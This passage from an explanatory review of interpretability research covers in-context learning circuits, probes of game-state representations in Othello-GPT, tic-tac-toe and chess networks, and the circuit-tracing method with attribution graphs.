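The readers favour recent entries, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first entry and the last. Without the brakes, the model tends to answer with whichever label came last. The brakes cancel this bias, so the order of the examples matters less.

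The position of a wrong example can also matter. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models several examples of a rule, such as addition, and changed the answer in one of them to fit a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, depending partly on where the wrong example was. Some heads in late layers shifted their support towards the wrong rule, and performance improved by more than 10 per cent when the researchers masked a few of the heads involved.

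### Why no single head is enough

Ablating twenty readers together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09. Each reader can already tell the classes apart to some degree, as it attends somewhat more to entries of the right class. Gao and Gao argue that a single head lacks output strength.

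Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can divide the margin into one contribution per component. In Qwen, no head directly contributes more than about 0.2 nats. Dividing the margin by this maximum gives the gain bound, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5).

The 1.3 nats in this calculation are the change in the margin when the new sentence is replaced by one of the other class. The margin averaged 0.68 nats on the twelve-example prompts. Four heads could supply that margin, and they could also produce the change, because a head's contribution can go from +0.2 to −0.2. In Qwen, 14 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80 per cent of it, far more than the minimum of four.

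The gain bound explains why many heads must write to the logits, but it doesn't fully explain why there are so many readers. Attention heads in the last six layers write nearly all of the margin, and they get part of their input from the readers. A few strong readers could in principle supply all the input these later heads need.

Gao and Gao tested whether a few readers could replace the others. Ablating seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin on prompts with rare-word labels by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The other readers apparently carry information that these three lack. It is not known why training spreads this information over so many heads.

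### Finding and describing a population of heads

A search for one responsible head can therefore fail even when there is a definite mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 one at a time. No ablation changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. A researcher could easily conclude from these results that the layers do nothing important for the task.

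They then ablated the highest-ranked heads together on new prompts. Ablating the 24 strongest brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Ablating the 20 strongest readers lowered it by 0.56, compared with no change for random heads. The new prompts were needed because heads can reach the top of a ranking of 288 small, noisy effects by chance.

We can also describe a population of heads by the direction it reads or writes. For a given task, the writer heads all add roughly the same direction to the label tokens, which is enough to distinguish two classes. The two heads that work out the new sentence's class write a different direction, almost at right angles to the first. Gao and Gao compared this second direction with the directions that the readers' queries use to find a match. The query directions accounted for 64 per cent of the squared length of what the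 two heads write, while a random subspace of the same dimension accounted for 4 per cent. The two heads therefore write the class in a form the readers can use, which would be hard to see by examining one reader at a time.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) supports this kind of description. Patching a small subspace of the residual stream recovered most of the examples' effect, while patching other subspaces of the same dimension had little effect.

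A single head is also often an awkward unit of analysis because it mixes several types of operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by type of operation, leaving out attention to sinks. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of that attention.

Even a head with a large effect may not have the role it seems to. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head that helps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct add and subtract clock times. Copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely by 1.21 nats. But as a control, copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34 nats, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

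Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had named were enough. At the final arrow, they kept those heads and the late MLPs and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from other prompts. When they kept 79 heads, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats on rare-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 on labels like "foo". When they kept random sets of about the same size instead, it fell to about 0.16 and −0.10, respectively.

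A larger set of 189 heads, 16 per cent of the model's 1,152, gave a higher margin than the intact model, partly because many of the omitted heads lower the margin. The 189 heads are enough to do the final lookup, but their higher margin means they don't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. The test also provides little evidence about how the model fills the entries, because the model processed the label tokens normally.

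### What the model cannot store

When the label depended on word parity, a word's third letter or a rule about digits, the model never learned which label went with which class, however many examples the prompt contained. Probes found no direction for these features at the arrow in any layer. But probes could read topic and sentiment by layer 13, and the model could learn labels for both.

Gao and Gao tested whether the missing key was the problem by adding a class direction by hand to both the matching entries and the final position of a parity prompt. Accuracy rose from chance (50 per cent) to 71 per cent. Adding the direction in only one of these places did not help, and neither did opening the gate.

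The later parts of the circuit can thus use a key they are given, but the model did not learn parity, because the researchers had already worked out which entries matched the new sentence. The link between what is readable and what the model can learn is also only a correlation, as Gao and Gao acknowledge. They found no step that resembled fitting a rule to the examples, and they conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval. If they are right, the model can use examples to learn which label to attach to a class it already represents, but not to learn a new class.

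### The same roles in different heads

All three models store the class and the label at the label token, and have reader heads as well as heads that oppose the answer. They differ in which heads fill these roles and in how strong the parts are.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader layers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of a changed sentence's effect that passes through twenty readers | 57–60% | All of it | 45–54% |
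| Heads that work out the new sentence's class | Two carry 40% of the effect | More heads, with no dominant pair | Many heads |
| Route from the readers to the logits | Late heads, late MLPs and directly | Late heads, late MLPs and directly | Directly |

Llama's gate is much weaker than Qwen's. When no label repeats, Llama still answers with a label 67 per cent of the time, compared with Qwen's 10 per cent. In Llama, the heads that score highest on a standard induction test keep the readers' attention on the sink, and ablating them raises the margin by about a nat. In SmolLM3 and Llama, ablating the repeat-detecting heads changed the gate signal as expected but did not have the expected effect on the answer, so only Qwen provides behavioural evidence for that connection.

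Gao and Gao count a result as replicated if it has the same sign and is distinguishable from zero while its control is not. This test is reasonable for establishing whether a role exists, but the effects differ in size by up to a factor of three. They also found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest single reader accounted for 22 per cent of the margin in the smallest model and 15 per cent in the largest, so the larger model relied less on any one head.

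### Limits and failed predictions

The study covers short sentences, mostly with two classes and up to twelve examples, apart from the failed test with eighteen. Gao and Gao do not claim that the account extends to instructions, longer tasks or many classes.

Two predictions besides the attention formula did poorly. Gao and Gao expected that ablating the seven heads that write most to the logits would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, a drop not distinguishable from zero. They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more harm in those prompts. Instead, the brakes were about as strong as after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples, and the readers became about three times as important in both cases. How the brakes arise in training is still unknown.

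### How large a circuit for the take-away game might be

Given these results, a single number of heads probably wouldn't describe the size of the circuit for the take-away game. Some steps might need few heads: *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored more than 80 per cent of the effect of patching them all, and Ye and colleagues identified 15 heads for off-by-one addition in Llama-3 8B. But if the model's margin for answering 3 rather than 1 were 2 nats and no head could add more than 0.2, at least ten heads would have to contribute directly, unless MLPs supplied part of the margin. The total would also depend on how much of the effect the researcher wanted the circuit to account for. In Qwen, for example, it takes 14 heads to account for half of an effect and 46 for most of it. If ablating heads one at a time hardly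 changed the margin, the researcher would still have to ablate the highest-ranked ones together, on new piles and rules, before concluding that those layers play no part in choosing the move.

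## Representing the state of a game and looking ahead

A model only has to look up entries already in its prompt to sort sentences under invented labels. In a game, the state changes with every move, and a player who thinks ahead also has to consider possible future states. Researchers usually start with a probe to find out whether a model keeps track of the current state or possible future ones.

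### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations at one layer and token position and predicts some property of the game, such as whether a certain square is empty. The researcher trains the probe on many game positions whose true state she can calculate, then tests it on new ones. The model's weights stay fixed.

A probe can predict the board accurately even if the network doesn't represent it, because the activations may contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe works out the board. This is less likely with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, than with a nonlinear one, which has a hidden layer of its own. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. That network's activations still contain some information about the moves, so a probe that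 computes the board from the moves should do nearly as well there. Researchers can also shuffle the labels before training to measure how well a probe can score by chance.

Even with good controls, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps explain why the model succeeds. Researchers can test for this by editing the activations until the probe's output changes to a different game state, then checking whether the model's moves change to match.

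### The board inside Othello-GPT

The standard example of this procedure comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full, but a reader has to work through the game to know each disc's current colour.

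*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

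Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li's group trained another copy of the network on data that left out every game beginning with one of them, a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Some boards in the test may have occurred in training through a different order of moves, but the network received only the moves, not the boards.

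The group then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Most of the nonlinear probe's success therefore came from what the network had learned, not from the probe's computation.

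To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one square of it, for example from white to black. They gradually adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded the new board from them. They had to repeat this in several layers, because later layers also draw on information the edit didn't change. In one example, the layer after the first edit turned the disc back to its original colour.

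They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that cannot arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game contained such a board, so this is strong evidence that the network's choice of moves depends on its internal board.

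### "Mine" and "yours"

Li's group concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

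| Method | What it reports for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state at that point in the game | Black, white or empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The network plays both sides, so "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and "yours" means the opposite. To find a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whether the disc is "mine" with whose turn it is. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network has the information. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researcher described the state differently from the way the network encodes it.

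The linear representation also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the residual stream to change a disc's owner, or the direction for "empty" to remove the disc. The average number of errors fell from about 2.7 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and to 0.02 when they removed a disc, so adding a single vector worked at least as well as the earlier method.

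It is less clear how the network computes the board. It can't update the board one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only 8 layers. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network may combine information from many moves at once. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even in a one-layer version.

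Nanda's group also found that the network has another way to find legal moves besides using its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler check could be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it probably uses both methods.

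Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features. But they trained these models on Othello games too, so the result doesn't show that a model can build a representation of the board from a prompt.

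### A board, or many local rules?

In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned a large collection of local rules of thumb, rather than learning the rules of Othello much as a person would, as the editing experiments might suggest. One of their examples is a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron responds regardless of the discs' colours, so its contribution must sometimes be wrong, and other components presumably correct it.

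In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such neurons. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activity of the neurons that followed rules well with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves. Its performance dropped sharply when they used each neuron's average activity instead.

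Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. Different patterns can make the same square a legal move, such as one along a diagonal or one along a row. For each square, they ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one such pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8 per cent of the positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions the network did not need them.

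These findings are consistent with the evidence for an internal board, because the local rules need a board to work on. Neurons like Lin's help update it, and the neurons in layers 5 and 6 use it to recognise legal moves. But the findings do challenge the idea that the network has a single general rule for trapping discs. It seems to have many detectors for particular squares and directions instead, and it had 20 million games to learn them from.

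A stronger test of a world model is whether the network treats the same board the same way regardless of how the game reached it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games didn't have this problem. The championship version also produced mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. Accurate probes and legal moves are therefore not enough to show that a model has a consistent picture of the game.

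Cao and colleagues studied illegal moves in Othello. An illegal move can go to an occupied square, fail to trap any discs, or be legal only for the other player. Linear probes at layer 5 could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish these three kinds of violation.

The group also tried to detect violations without any labels, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one in about 68 per cent of random pairings, where 50 per cent would be chance. This rose to about 75 per cent when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. The method compares the turns before a move with the turns from that move on, so it can identify a violation only in hindsight. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing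 these activations would make the network break a rule.

### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to general language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One version of the training rewarded legal moves, and another rewarded best moves. After training, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found a best move in 74 per cent of positions. Before training, none of the models got above 8 per cent when it had to answer in the same format.

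The researchers measured how prominent various properties of the game were inside the model by how cleanly the main axis of a map of the activations separated positions by each property. They also trained linear probes on the raw activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Prominence in layer 12, before and after training | Probe score in a middle layer, before and after |
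|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced block | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning made the stage of the game 8.5 times as prominent, but a probe could already read it perfectly before training. Nagar and Tan conclude that the training rearranged information the model already had without adding any. They say that strategy and symmetry stayed at noise level, which is a little too strong for strategy, since its prominence more than doubled. One of their linear probes also scored 0.65 for strategy, while the best of 999 probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.56. They acknowledge elsewhere that this information was present but limited and unchanging.

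The model's behaviour agrees with the weak result for symmetry. When a board was rotated or reflected, it chose the corresponding move only 57 per cent of the time, whether or not it had trained on boards of that shape.

Nagar and Tan used activation patching to find where in the model the choice of move depends on the board. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the residual stream at the answer position from one board to the other. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. At layers 13, 17 and 21, the patch didn't change the model's behaviour.

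This result fits poorly with the conclusion that the model improved by relying more on the properties that became prominent. Those properties changed most in the middle layers, where patching the answer position had no effect. The probes also read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed any strategy it worked out while writing.

The study gives a clear example of a model not acting on something a probe can read. The probes distinguished possible boards from impossible ones perfectly, but the model responded to impossible boards with ordinary moves. Nagar and Tan note that nobody had trained the model to reject impossible boards, and that the probes may have relied partly on the number of pieces.

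### Looking ahead in chess

A network can keep track of the board without planning ahead. The best evidence that a network can look ahead within a single forward pass comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part that proposes moves, without the search that normally checks them. This part is a 15-layer transformer with one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each token.

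Most chess positions are easy enough to judge without looking ahead, so the group selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should have some information about h4 while still choosing the knight move.

The researchers changed one detail of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that altered Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the comparison would isolate what Leela did better. They then patched the activations of one square at a time.

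At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by 0.55. In the example, the most important square was at first the one with the changed piece, then h4 in the middle layers, and finally g6, where the knight lands.

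One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight connecting those squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Leela also has attention heads that follow how a particular piece moves. The group counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from its new square. The group tested this by blocking the information that heads for the piece making the third move take from the square it moves to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

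A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, but the same probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence that Leela considers a future move of its own before choosing the current one. They don't show how it does so, or whether it compares several lines of play. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work and reports that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though how much it does this varies a lot between positions.

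### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network that looks ahead may still make a bad move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move it would make if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, Leela would have made the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. Using the same filters as Jenner's group, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

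With 15 layers, some will favour the right move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, head and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last attention heads, so the final MLP must have changed the choice.

The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly aggressive ones, such as sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the group changed the activations to weaken Leela's preference for safe moves, the network solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This general preference, which is sensible in most positions, had apparently overridden the look-ahead.

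Planning also appears in networks that aren't transformers. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes on to targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a Sokoban-playing network for concepts useful for planning. They found that it forms plans internally and that altering those plans could steer its behaviour. This network is recurrent and can run the same layers several times before it moves, which a language model can't do within one forward pass.

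### State built from the prompt

All these networks learned their games in training. Studies of state that a model builds from its prompt alone mostly use simpler material than a game. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned familiar words to the points of a grid, a ring or a hexagonal pattern. The prompt listed only the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. As Llama-3.1-8B processed more of the walk, its internal representations of the words shifted to match the pattern, which was unrelated to the words' ordinary meanings.

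A simpler process than building a map from the prompt could also produce this pattern. Words that are neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the text. If some heads just mix information from each word with information from the word before it, neighbours will become more similar even if the model has no representation of a grid. An induction head could then continue the walk by copying a word that followed the current one earlier.

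Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on two graphs to test whether a model infers a map or copies earlier steps. At intermediate mixtures, the model represented both graphs, in separate sets of directions at right angles to each other. Patching the residual stream in late layers transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs also moved the predictions in the expected direction, while random vectors of the same size and vectors made from shuffled labels did not. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers the structure and copies earlier steps at the same time. These results are reasonable evidence that the model represents which graph the walk is on, but weaker evidence that it could use the graph to work out something new, such as a route between two distant words.

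*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use the structure they learn from a walk on a graph. In one condition, the model has to continue the walk immediately. In another, an instruction comes between the walk and the question, so the model has to use what it learned several tokens earlier. The models learned the graph's structure but had difficulty using it. Forming a map of a game in the activations and using that map to play may therefore be separate abilities.

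A model can also learn from its prompt how good an action is. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three tasks. In two of them, choices led to rewards, and in the third, the model had to predict the next point on a graph. The researchers looked for a quantity called the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected:

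error = reward + *γ* × (value of the best next action) − (previous estimate of the action's value)

*γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the model had estimated an action's value at 4. The action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5, so the estimate should go up.

The group used sparse autoencoders to find features in Llama that closely matched these errors. Intervening on these features confirmed that they help the model compute the errors and the values of actions. Llama learned to do this even though it was trained only to predict text. But this kind of learning depends on past outcomes, while looking ahead requires evaluating moves before they are made.

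### What carries over to an unfamiliar game

None of this research gave a language model an unfamiliar game and then tested for both an internal representation of the game's state and look-ahead. The methods from Othello and chess should still work for such a study, and the practical lessons should still apply. For example, a probe may fail because the model represents the state from the current player's point of view.

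The components are much less likely to carry over. Leela has heads for knight moves because it trained on a huge number of chess games, and Othello-GPT has neurons for particular lines of squares for a similar reason. A language model that has only read the rules of a new game has had no such training. It would have to represent the state and look ahead using general components, such as heads that retrieve a rule or copy a number. The work on graphs and rewards suggests that a model can form a new structure and learn new values from a prompt, but there is no comparable evidence that it can look ahead in a new game.

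### Probing the pile and the value of each move

In the take-away game, a probe at the token "5" would easily find the size of the pile, because the token is that number. Probing the final word, "take", for the pile size and for whether each permitted move wins or loses would be more informative. With 5 counters and moves of 1, 3 or 4, taking 3 wins and the other two moves lose. A probe trained under a single rule could succeed even if the model had stored only the number 5, because the probe itself could learn which moves win for each pile size. The researcher should therefore train it on many sets of permitted moves and test it on sets it has never seen, with random weights and shuffled labels as the usual controls. If the probe still worked, she could edit the activations so that taking 1 counted as winning and taking 3 as losing, and check whether the model's answer changed from 3 to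 1. She could also change the stored pile from 5 to 6, where the right move is to take 4. If the answer changed to 4, the model would be computing its move from the stored pile. If only the edit to the win and loss values changed the answer as expected, the probe's direction for the pile would probably not be the one the model uses to choose its move.

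## Tracing a circuit with attribution graphs

Patching shows which components matter to an answer, but not what they compute. A probe can detect a property in the activations, but the researcher has to think of that property first, and with an unfamiliar game she may not guess what the model computes to choose a move. Circuit tracing works backward from the predicted token to the features that contributed to it, which can include some that nobody thought to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, including Bricken, introduced this version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influence one another and the predicted token.

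### Replacing the MLPs

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen's team therefore trained a transcoder as a substitute for the MLP. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, the transcoder takes the MLP's input and closely approximates the MLP's output using a small number of active features.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, or zero if that product is below a threshold. The transcoder multiplies the decoder vector by this activation and adds the result to its output. Training reduces the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

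A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of the layer it reads from and all later ones. Cross-layer features shorten the graph when a model keeps strengthening the same information across layers. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph had those features only in layer 1.

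A shorter graph is easier to read but can be less accurate. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits it.

### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. The 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model they used in many of their examples.

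A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original one. For each prompt, the group therefore builds a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the numbers by which it rescales (normalises) the residual stream.
2. Keep these values fixed.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's.

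The local version matches all the original model's logits exactly, but only because the error terms make up any difference. The match would be exact even with a useless transcoder, because the error terms would supply everything. The useful measure is how much of the answer comes from features rather than from error terms.

Fixing the attention patterns and the rescaling makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier in the model. The only remaining non-linear step is the feature's threshold.

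### A graph with three features

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from one feature to a later one has the value

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is how much one unit of the source adds to the target's input through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, without passing through another feature.

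Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*, and its graph has only three features. The numbers here are invented.

| Source | Activation | Target | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | "Texas" feature | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Error term | – | "Texas" feature | – | 1.0 |
| "Texas" feature | 4 | Logit of *Austin* | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Capital" feature | 3 | Logit of *Austin* | 0.4 | 1.2 |
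| "Dallas" feature | 5 | Logit of *Austin* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | Logit of *Austin* | – | 0.3 |

The edges into "Texas" add up to 4, so its activation is 4 if its threshold is lower than 4. The edges into the logit also add up to 4. "Dallas" contributes 0.5 directly and 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 through "Texas", so the graph predicts that switching "Dallas" off will lower the logit from 4 to 2. But if the threshold of "Texas" is 1.5, its remaining input of 1 is too small to activate it, and the logit falls to 1.5. The edges describe the model as it ran on this prompt, and a large change can have effects they don't predict.

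A real graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The procedure expresses the size of each edge as a share of the total input to the node it enters, then adds up each node's influence on the output along all paths. In the example, "Texas" supplies 50 per cent of the logit's input and "Dallas" supplies 12.5 per cent. "Dallas" also supplies 75 per cent of the input to "Texas", so its total influence is 12.5 + 0.75 × 50 = 50 per cent. The error terms account for 7.5 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 per cent. If "Dallas" and "Capital" get all their input from the prompt's tokens, the remaining 80 per cent traces back to the prompt. This share is the replacement score.

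Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduced the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

The researchers then grouped features by hand. For example, three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts could count as one when only the word's first letter mattered. This takes judgement, because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

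The last step is to change the activations of each group of features in the original model, often to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. But the discrepancies between whole patterns of change in the local replacement model and the original grew substantially over later layers. Attribution graphs are therefore better evidence for a short chain of features than for one that spans most of the model.

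### Two steps to a state capital

The Dallas prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the link from Dallas to Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote *Austin*, but there was also a direct path from "Dallas" to *Austin*.

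When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered *Sacramento*. This is stronger evidence than suppressing features gives, because a general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce a specific new answer. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the later steps may be partly specialised for states.

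The model learned all these facts in training, but the same structure would also be useful in a game. The model computes an intermediate result that isn't in the prompt and uses it for the next step within one forward pass.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, so it did not start looking for a rhyme only at the end. These features received input from features for the rhyming sound and contributed to the choice of the final word.

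When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote different words in the middle of the line, which led towards "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. This changed the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word there made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

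This is good evidence that the model can choose a target and write towards it. But the 70 per cent figure measures how well an intervention works, not how often Haiku plans. The group found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku had improvised the others or had planned them in a way the transcoder missed.

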